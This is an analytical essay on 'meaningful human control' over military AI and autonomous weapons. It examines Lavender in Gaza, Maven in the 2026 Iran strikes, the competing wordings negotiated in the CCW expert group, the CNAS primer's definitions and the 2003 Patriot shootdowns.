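The most detailed public account of routine approval in war concerns Lavender, an AI system. According to press reports, the Israeli army used it in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. People still had to approve and carry out the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) appeared on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. It is based on interviews with six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, as The Conversation notes. They alleged that the Lavender system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine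 the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

The reported error rate was 10%. In an opinion column about the investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave as examples a person with the same name as a Hamas member and a person who had inherited a phone number. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could approve 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them in error. Checking the target's sex would catch an error only if the person was a woman, so a man who shared a militant's name would pass. The check involved slightly more than pressing a button when a light bulb comes on, because a reviewer who saw a woman could stop the strike, but it did almost nothing to establish whether a man on the list was a militant.

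The Israeli army rejected this description, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that its information systems were merely tools for analysts. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. A legal article in *JUSTICE* also credits the army with procedural safeguards and with promoting "a culture of critical use of the system".

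The two accounts conflict on what Lavender was for, but they could both be partly right about the review. An army can have a directive that requires independent examination and a unit in which people spend 20 seconds on it, which would be formal compliance. The same accounts could also arise if six disaffected insiders had described only the worst examples. Without the army's own logs, an outsider cannot tell how typical the 20 seconds was.

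Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Drawing on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the way the army used Lavender reflected its rules of engagement, meaning the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept. They mention this only in a footnote, and it does not settle the matter, but it points to a weakness in the common view that Lavender is an example of automation bias. Even in Abraham's account, the army had told officers that they could adopt the lists, so excessive trust in a computer does not explain the reviewers' carelessness.

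*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Interviews with insiders cannot separate these causes. The difference matters for the remedy, because training might reduce automation bias but would do little about pressure to approve targets.

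The reporting suggests a change over time, which the experiments could not show. According to Fortune (2024), the earlier rule allowed an assassination only after a thorough assessment had found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. The alleged practice after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was far looser. The army also seems to have tolerated more civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said in a report carried by the NZ Herald that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, put the figure in the Gaza war at about 15 for a low-level one. If those figures are right, a reviewer who took an hour over each target would have made fewer mistakes about identity but would still have approved strikes under a very permissive rule.

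This evidence does not show that approval must become routine. The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, and an army that wanted careful review could devote the resources to it. But the objection holds even if only some armies let approval become routine, and if Abraham's sources are accurate, at least one came close to that within months of going to war.

### Strikes on Iran in 2026

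The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved targeting software on a larger scale. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. According to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues, Maven brought senior commanders the information for a decision in minutes, down from hours or days.

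The speed and scale are therefore well reported, but much less is known about what the people approving the strikes did. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That figure is not comparable to the 20 seconds in Gaza, because it does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have studied the first day's targets for months. To estimate the time per target, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and when they started.

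O'Connor reports that some former officials think the software largely did what its programmers intended, but that the humans reviewing its output may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that armies deploy such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. This is informed opinion about incentives rather than testimony from someone who approved strikes, so the evidence on human review is thinner for Iran than for Gaza. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but it does not report whether they questioned any.

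The allegations about civilian deaths are more serious but hard to connect to the approval step. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This outsider's interpretation does not establish that software proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike had seen.

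Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined the broader American record and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. If he is right, people who defend fast approvals by saying the machine is more careful than they are have yet to prove it. But deaths could have risen after the software arrived because of more strikes, looser rules, worse intelligence or careless approval, and the number of deaths is not enough to tell which. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such an audit could at least establish what the person who approved a strike like the one on Minab had seen.

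## Whether a different adjective would help

The phrase "meaningful human control" fails the least-effort test because an army that no outsider judges can say its programmers have already supplied the control. Governments and scholars have suggested several other wordings, but none of their adjectives would rule out rubber-stamp approval. Some proposals also change the noun or the verb, and those changes matter more.

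### Why Article 36 preferred "meaningful"

Article 36 was willing to treat "meaningful" as a placeholder, but it had reasons for choosing the word. In a 2016 briefing paper, it argued that "meaningful" is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context. It thought "effective" and "sufficient" direct attention to an outcome, whereas "meaningful" starts from a principle. It also liked that the word suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

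The argument about outcomes is good. If a treaty required "effective" control, an army with a very accurate weapon could point to its record of hitting lawful targets, even if its operators approved every shot without looking. Davidovic's imagined targeting system, whose operators make fewer mistakes once the developers remove the information that made them hesitate, would do well under that rule. The word "meaningful" at least raises the question of what the person contributed.

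The argument about human meaning is weaker because it relies on readers to infer that sense from the word "meaningful". An army that keeps a list of approvals and calls them all meaningful is using the word in the administrative sense that Article 36 wanted to avoid.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American wording is slightly older. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, requires weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...".

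The United States defends "appropriate" on the grounds that weapons and situations differ. In a passage that Zamani quotes for the Lieber Institute, the US government denies that there is any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and adds that a computer might perform some functions better than a person. This is a serious reason, because the crew of a warship cannot consider each incoming missile, and a rule that made them try might get them killed. "Appropriate" lets one directive cover both that ship and a drone over a city.

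The word "appropriate" also permits a very low minimum. The department decides what is appropriate, and for a function that a computer performs better, it could decide that the appropriate level of human judgment at the moment of attack is none. The verb "allow" leaves another gap. A weapon with an informative screen and a working "reject" button allows judgment, so it complies and could pass a review before fielding, even if a unit later sends through so many targets that nobody reads the screen. Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would not narrow this second gap.

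The directive separately requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act lawfully and with "appropriate care". This requirement covers use as well as design, but it relies on the same adjective.

The United States also had a reason for choosing "judgment" over "control" that resembles the rubber-stamp objection. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if he or she only pressed a button reflexively to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. This is right if control means working the switches. But judgment without control is no better, because a commander's careful thought about a weapon that nobody can aim, limit or stop will make no difference to what it hits.

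### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, needed wording that governments with opposed views could accept, so he combined the two nouns in the draft as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes how delegates received the phrase at an online meeting on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in May 2025. Australia, Britain, Germany and others supported it. Brazil called it an elegant way to reflect that the control required varies with the weapon, the environment and the mission. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred "meaningful".

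Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. The American delegation said that it was new, that international humanitarian law did not require it, and that states did not agree on what it meant. The delegation also thought that treating judgment and control as a single standard would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to set out the existing legal rules in detail, with specific measures for applying them. In an earlier submission quoted by Zamani, the United States had said that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed such fixed formulas.

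The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive. The Pentagon interprets its own directive, whereas other governments would also interpret a treaty. The legal complaint is stronger. Britain and Australia accepted that human control is not a separate requirement of existing law, although Britain thought it essential for obeying that law. Austria replied that states were free to create new rules, as they had for cluster munitions.

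An army that wanted to do as little review as possible would exploit the word "context". It could say that when hundreds of targets arrive in an hour, the context allows only a glance at each, so a glance is appropriate. Human Rights Watch told the May meeting that the level of judgement and control "should determine whether a context is appropriate not the other way around". On that view, if operators in a crowded city would have only seconds to look, the army should not use the weapon there. "Context-appropriate" is compatible with both readings.

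### How the text lost its adjective

Changes to the GGE's draft show how little the adjective can matter. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of 8 November 2024 prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, kept the adjective but dropped the prohibition. Under this later version, such judgement and control is "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. An army that ignored the requirement would therefore be disregarding a recommendation rather than breaking a ban.

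Human Rights Watch made this point to the group in January 2026. It asked for an explicit ban on systems that by their nature rule out such control, whether the text called that control "meaningful" or "context-appropriate", and said that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". It also wanted the chair to restore a passage requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Acheson (2026) reports similar requests from others that month in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

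By July the chair's draft report again included requirements of this kind, and in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep them. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources who say that American and Russian diplomats deleted the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of the September talks. If that is accurate, the deletion probably did more harm than losing any adjective describing "control" would, because an operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little to base an approval on.

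The adjective also disappeared from the phrase. The ICRC's paper describes the July draft as requiring simply "human judgement and control". In the final week, the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment", and delegates argued about where "human" should go. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that session, records the discussion. Israel welcomed the change because the old order could lead people to think that a human must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only the judgment, readers might think a machine could control itself.

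A later sentence in the chair's proposal mattered more. It let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. Pakistan in effect applied the least-effort test, warning that this determination "could become a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it". A state could meet the requirement by deciding in advance and in good faith that a weapon's use would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Similarly, Nigeria did not want indirect control to permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become merely remote or procedural.

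Ireland proposed adding that people must remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant control. It said that if the law requires a judgment at some point, somebody must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. Norway's reading seems workable, and it would exclude more rubber stamps than any adjective would, because an approval would count only if a refusal could have changed what the weapon did.

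The group adopted its report on 4 September. The chair later presented it at a preparatory meeting and described a requirement of control and human judgment, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made but thought it an adequate basis for negotiations. The word "meaningful" now appears mainly outside the draft. After the November conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, the ICRC again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", Jurist reported.

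### "Good faith human judgement and care"

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and suggested replacing it with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations thought the proposed wording too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

It has some merit, because commanders act on incomplete information and it would be unfair to treat an honest and careful mistake as a crime. In September, Israel spoke favourably of a related American suggestion that people should weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time.

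However, it is probably the weakest of the official wordings as a safeguard against rubber stamps. Suppose a trusted superior has told the person in the light-bulb room that the bulb goes on only for enemy tanks. The person believes this, watches the bulb closely and never presses the button by accident. He or she is acting in good faith and with as much care as the job permits. In September, Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the obligation whatever the weapon could do.

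Whoever designed such a room was careless, as a defender could point out, and an investigator who took "care" seriously might work back to the designer. But under that phrase the investigator would look first at whether the operator was honest, and the operator may have been. Under a requirement of human control, the investigator would have to consider how the job was set up.

### "Mindful" control

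Holland Michel, by contrast, wants to demand more of the operator. He finds "meaningful" vague and also "much too passive", since an army can have the means of control without anybody using them. He would replace it with "mindful", so that control becomes something a person does at the time. The mindful user is "present, conscious, and undistracted", and pays attention to both the target and the wider situation. He wants the standard to apply to all military AI, so it would also cover targeting software such as Lavender, which is not an autonomous weapon.

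Holland Michel's best argument concerns metacognition, the awareness of one's own state of mind. An operator with this awareness would consider whether prejudice was making some kinds of target look more suspicious. They would notice when they were too tired or stressed to decide well, or lacked the information to decide at all. Holland Michel says a growing body of research has found that extensive use of AI weakens these abilities, so armies would have to work to maintain them. None of the official wordings mentions any of this, although the December 2025 draft included a request for states to mitigate automation bias.

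Metacognition would help an operator who trusts a machine too much, but it would do less for one who has to meet a quota. An operator who realises that he or she is exhausted still needs permission to stop, and one who realises that the screen shows too little still needs someone to supply more information. When approval is a rubber stamp because the operator is not free to refuse, being mindful would make the operator more aware of the problem but would not fix it.

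Holland Michel also says that mindfulness sets a "measurable" bar, but does not propose a way to measure it. Much of the evidence about an operator's attention would have to come from the operator, who has a strong incentive to report having paid attention. An eye tracker could show that someone looked at a picture for ten seconds, but not what they thought about it. The reluctant army would therefore send its operators on a mindfulness course and have them declare on the approval form that they are paying attention, which would be true of some of them. An independent investigator might still make "mindful" hard to game, but the same is true of any open-ended standard.

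Speed is also a difficulty. Holland Michel argues that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act", so the standard would slow decisions to a human pace. That sounds like an improvement for a planned strike on a building. For a ship's defensive gun, it means either that the gun is unacceptable or that the mindful act is the decision to switch it on. The second answer is more sensible, but that decision may come minutes or hours before the shot. Holland Michel would then have accepted some of the distance between person and attack that made him call "meaningful" passive.

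His suggestion for the interface, a compulsory cross-check for civilians before the system unlocks approval, is much better than his adjective. Designers use the term *cognitive forcing* for features like this, which make people think before they decide. The cross-check specifies what the operator must do, when they must do it and what fact they must establish. Engineers can build such a lock, and inspectors can test it by planting a civilian in a simulated target area and seeing whether the operator notices. The lock also does not depend on the word "mindful", since a treaty calling for "meaningful" or "appropriate" control could require it too.

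The lock makes people check only what its designers thought of. A compulsory search for nearby civilians would not have revealed that a man alone in a field had the same name as a militant, and neither would the reported check that Lavender's targets were male. If the second source draws on the same sensor as the first, the check may repeat the original mistake. Every check also takes time, so a commander who wants more strikes has a reason to ask for an exemption. One reader of the essay predicted that armies would bypass mindful control whenever it got in the way of an operation.

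Holland Michel admits that it may be too late to change the official vocabulary. As a fallback, he suggests using mindfulness as a standard for judging whether control is meaningful. That is a more promising use of the word, because it would help explain the established phrase rather than replace it.

### "Meaningful human deliberation"

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute would keep "meaningful" but replace "control" with "deliberation". According to Holland Michel, this is meant to make human reasoning a non-negotiable part of decisions to use force. Drinkall's proposal is close to Asaro's view that the law requires people to deliberate about the lives at stake.

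A person who presses a button every time a light comes on is not deliberating, even on a generous reading of the word, though an army might plausibly say that person is in control of the weapon. Deliberation also takes time and often leaves traces, such as questions to an analyst or a disagreement between two officers.

But the reluctant army could hold a five-minute meeting each morning, go through the day's targets, record that a discussion took place and approve them all. Without the word "control", the phrase also no longer clearly requires the deliberation to have any effect. Officers could sincerely debate the use of a weapon that was already in the air and that they could not recall. Holland Michel thinks his own wording keeps the emphasis on thought without losing the idea of control, and on this point it is safer.

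### A contract that requires control where something else does

A contract from early 2026 sets no standard for human control, and so avoids the choice of adjective. The Department of Defense had pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Varella quotes the contract's "alleged wording", under which OpenAI's system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if the law, a regulation or department policy requires human control.

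If that is the wording, it is unclear which cases the clause covers. The American delegation in Geneva maintains that international law does not require human control as such. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the department chose over "control". On a literal reading, then, neither source contains the requirement that the clause relies on. "Human control" could be read more charitably as a loose name for whatever the directive requires, but then the clause adds no new limit on how the military may use the system, and the department could loosen it by rewriting its own policy.

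The word "independently" makes the clause even easier to satisfy. If a person presses a button to confirm each target, the department can say that the software is not directing the weapon independently. The light-bulb room would therefore satisfy the clause even where another rule required human control. The clause might still help OpenAI, which could claim a breach of contract if the department ignored its own policy.

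### What a word can change

If only the adjective in a requirement changes, an army that judges itself and shows nobody else the evidence can call the same approval meaningful, appropriate or mindful. The adjective does change what a critic has to argue. Against "appropriate", the critic must show that the level of judgement was wrong for the circumstances, which usually takes information that only the army has. "Meaningful" gives the critic a slightly easier start, because the army can fairly be expected to explain what its operator contributed. But this helps little unless somebody can make the army answer.

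Article 36 and the United States disagree less about the wording than they appear to. At the May 2025 meeting, Article 36 described both "meaningful human control" and the rival "context-appropriate" wording as an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance. The American delegation thought the shorthand would cause confusion, but it also wanted specific measures. South Korea also preferred to discuss measures, and asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed. Article 36 has the better case for keeping some general phrase, since no list of measures will anticipate every weapon, and a stated purpose helps people apply the list to new ones. Almost any of the adjectives would work in such a phrase.

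The noun "control" has a legal effect that the adjective lacks. The United States and Australia treat control only as a means of complying with the law of war. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record before the adoption of the September report that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law. If these governments are right, an officer who approves a strike without looking and happens to hit a lawful target may have broken no rule about control. If a treaty made human control a duty in its own right, the same approval would be a violation even if the target was lawful. This difference is probably why governments that resist the word "control" have fought harder over it than over any adjective.

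## The defense analysts' primer and the definitions it answered

Whatever adjective precedes "human control", the control itself needs a definition. Two campaign groups had tried to provide one by March 2015, when Horowitz and Scharre published their primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Horowitz and Scharre thought the campaigners had partly described an ideal that soldiers have hardly ever met. They proposed to look instead at how people control the weapons armies already use. This gave them a more practical definition, but they largely assumed that people do control those weapons, even though the crews of one of them, the Patriot missile system, had shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

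### The campaigners' definitions

In *Killer Robots*, its paper of April 2013, Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The first is that the operator and the people planning the attack have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The second is that a person does something positive to start the attack. The third is that those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome. Article 36 said that the list might not be complete.

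Two of these requirements do little to exclude a rubber stamp, because pressing a button is a positive action and an army can easily hold the person who pressed it to account. Only the requirement for information rules out the light-bulb room. The demand for a reason is especially useful because, by Abraham's account, the officers who approved Lavender's targets did not have to find out why the machine had chosen someone.

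Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, criticizes all three. She says the law of war already requires attackers to gather this information, that a compulsory human action gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does. The last claim is too strong, since an operator who expects to answer for a strike may take more care over it. But she is right that punishing someone after an attack does not give them control over it.

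The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts to which Article 36's staff belonged, asked for much more. In a statement to the first Geneva meeting, ICRAC (2014) set out three "minimum necessary conditions":

1. Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the area under attack, and must be in a position to notice and respond if anything has changed since the planning stage.
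2. There must be "active cognitive participation" in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm might follow.
3. There must be a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

The second condition addresses rubber-stamp approval more directly than anything in Article 36's list, because it requires both thought and time to think. The first condition is easier to criticize, since no commander knows everything about a target area.

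### Starting from weapons in use

Horowitz and Scharre began by asking what meaningful human control was for. Some people regard it as a way to make sure that attackers obey existing law, and others as a new requirement on top of that law. Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between these views, but said that on either one a definition should address three concerns: whether anyone is legally accountable, whether people remain morally responsible for killing, and whether a weapon might do great harm if it malfunctioned.

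Horowitz and Scharre then added that states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they now use without controversy, particularly if some of those weapons reduce civilian casualties. The definition also has to work on land, at sea and in the air. So Horowitz and Scharre went through the main kinds of engagement to see what people contribute to each.

When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in a room is a combatant. A pilot bombing a fixed target may rely on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who chose it days earlier, while a pilot supporting ground troops may rely on a controller on the ground. Nobody in these cases has all the relevant information. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that people may rely on each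 other's judgements, with each answerable for their own part, as long as this reliance does not become "blind trust".

A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range is a harder case, because the pilot depends on machines. Read strictly, ICRAC's conditions would count this pilot as lacking control. The pilot is aware only of what the sensors detect, a few seconds is hardly enough time to deliberate about accidental effects, and some missiles cannot be recalled after launch. But the pilot knows how the missile behaves and can decide not to fire it. Article 36's list fits the case better because "adequate" information can come from a radar, which is why Horowitz and Scharre preferred "adequate" to ICRAC's "full".

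At least 30 countries have supervised defensive systems such as Phalanx, in which the crew activates and supervises the gun but does not approve each shot. Whether this satisfies Article 36's requirement of a positive action depends on what counts as an attack. If each burst of fire is an attack, the gun does not meet the requirement, but if defending the ship over several minutes is one attack, switching the gun on is enough. Article 36 had accepted that a single attack might include several targets. It also knew the argument that these weapons are acceptable because the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on what the limits on place and time should be.

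The precedent is also narrower than the number of countries suggests. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) noted in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a briefing for diplomats, that armed forces had so far used these systems only to defend bases and occupied vehicles, with a person supervising. Accepting a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea does not commit anyone to accepting a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town.

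### The catapult and the thrown rock

Horowitz and Scharre objected to ICRAC's demand for full awareness because people have used weapons without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. They also objected to the demand for a way to abort, saying that people have launched projectiles they could not call back since the first human threw a rock. Only some modern weapons can be called back. The previous year, Scharre had argued in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that ICRAC's conditions, interpreted strictly, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult.

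The catapult example is a good objection to the word "full". The point that a rock can't be called back is weaker, because ICRAC asked for a way to stop the *attack*, not the projectile, and the crew can still stop loading the catapult. The law of war already expects something similar. Article 36 (2016) cites a rule in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions under which attackers should be able to cancel or suspend an attack. On this reading, ICRAC's third condition is mainly a problem for weapons that keep choosing targets when no one can stop them any more, which is much of what worries people about autonomous weapons. A single guided missile is still a hard case, because the attack may consist of one launch.

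ICRAC also did not seek to ban every weapon that failed its conditions. The same statement says that Phalanx and similar systems "may be acceptable" when used defensively against military objects, because they work in predictable surroundings with little risk to civilians and under constant human monitoring. It urged caution about expanding their role. This exception makes ICRAC's position more reasonable but less consistent. A Phalanx crew has no time to deliberate about each incoming missile, so ICRAC could accept a weapon that failed the conditions it called a "minimum". Horowitz and Scharre do not mention the exception, and they built their own definition around existing weapons of this kind.

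### Three components under the least-effort test

Horowitz and Scharre derived three components from their survey: informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, and tested weapons with trained operators. A reluctant army that obeys the wording with as little effort as possible could meet each of them.

The first component requires decisions "about the use of weapons", not about individual attacks. The army could therefore have a commander read a briefing on Monday and consciously decide to switch a weapon on for the week. This is not a pure rubber stamp, since the commander could have left the weapon off, but nobody would have considered any of the attacks that followed. It would also be difficult for an outsider to check how much thought went into the decision, because a log can show only that the commander made it and when.

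The second component is more demanding, because it specifies what the information is for. But it requires people only to *have* enough information, so the army could meet it by supplying a thick file and no time to read it. The army could also spread the information among several people, each of whom assumed that somebody else had checked for civilians. An outsider could at least examine what was on the screen and in the file. If nobody had any information about civilians near the target, the army would have failed to meet the requirement, whatever its forms recorded. But the outsider would still not know whether a person who had the information had used it.

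Testing and training leave the most evidence. There should be test reports, training schedules and exercise results, and an inspector could repeat an exercise with a false target to see whether the crew noticed. A state could comply with little effort by testing the machine without its crew and training the crew only to press the right buttons in the right order. A month after the primer appeared, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) made this a little harder by specifying that testing should take place in "a realistic operating environment", though CNAS took no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control. Even good records would show only what a crew could do, not what it did in a particular attack, and outsiders may never see them. In 2013, Article 36 noted that Britain did not publish its weapon reviews and kept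 its rules of engagement confidential.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. The US Army had tested it for two decades and trained its crews before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. They successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine of them and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in the other two, killing three aircrew. The Army asked its research laboratory to find out how the two shootdowns had happened, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarised the results. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

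The system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and they trusted the classification because they had little reason to doubt it. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. According to Hawley, the Army's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and its board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

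Commanders had already tried to restore human control before the second shootdown. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the loss of the Tornado they wanted a "second look" before the system fired, so units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the units should prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its own seeker to look for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

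The director gave an order that caused the weapon to fire, but had not meant to fire at anything. By the primer's components, the order was conscious but uninformed. The crews also lacked information they needed, since nobody had told them how unreliable the classifications could be. The Army might have met the third component on paper, because it had held the tests and certified the crews. But an inspector who only counted tests and certificates would have missed the fault in the test results that later contributed to the deaths.

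Hawley also describes something very close to formal compliance. For about 20 years, Patriot and similar systems had been required to have "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers confidently said they met the requirement even when that meant little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. This is one insider's judgement, but few outsiders could have observed Patriot for as long.

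Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. After they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automating air defence. A member of the team investigating the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

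The general who requested the laboratory's study was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" among the operators. *Myths of Automation Part 2* observes that this explanation blames the operators. The Army's board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

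### Accepted weapons and controlled weapons

Horowitz and Scharre cite these shootdowns in a footnote as a real example of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and no human is responsible. Yet a few pages later, they say that operators of supervised defensive systems make informed decisions, have sufficient information and keep effective control. Patriot in automatic mode is such a system, and its operators in 2003 met none of these conditions.

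The footnote cites Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005). *The Human Side of Automation* is mostly about supervising automated systems in general, and it says little about the incidents except that the system had misclassified its targets. The ignored test results and the rote training appear in Hawley's 2007 report, which the primer does not cite. The shootdowns are also an imperfect example of an accountability gap, because the board found someone to hold responsible. The tactical director looks more like one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

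Horowitz and Scharre could reply that the three components are a standard that Patriot's crews failed to meet, and that it correctly identifies what went wrong. This is a strong reply. Scharre wrote in 2014 that a major factor in the shootdowns was that people did not fully understand how the weapon functioned, which the components on information and training are meant to prevent. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system and found that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. A badly run Patriot unit therefore does not prove that nobody can control a defensive system.

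But this reply undermines the argument from existing weapons. If the Army could field Patriot for nearly 20 years without training its crews to control it properly, a weapon's accepted use is poor evidence that anybody controls it. The survey describes how each kind of engagement is supposed to work, but finding out whether operators really make informed decisions requires observing them or studying their mistakes, as Hawley did. Bode and Watts, who trace a gradual loss of human control in air defence systems, cite an estimate that 89 states operate some kind of air defence, so a definition that accommodated all current practice would have to be very broad.

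The Army's changes included a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). That put a person back in the loop, but requiring consent does not make operators better at judging what is on the screen. Hawley wanted expert operators who could think critically about unfamiliar situations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly recommended training with "unbriefed surprises". In later tests of upgraded software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. By 2017, Hawley thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

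He did not conclude that armies should give up such weapons. People who had to approve each shot would be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrived at once. He agrees with Horowitz and Scharre on this, and any workable rule probably has to allow some weapons that fire faster than people can think. But allowing these weapons does not mean that the people supervising them have meaningful control. An army might have good reasons to use a weapon it controls poorly, and it would be more honest to say so than to stretch the definition.

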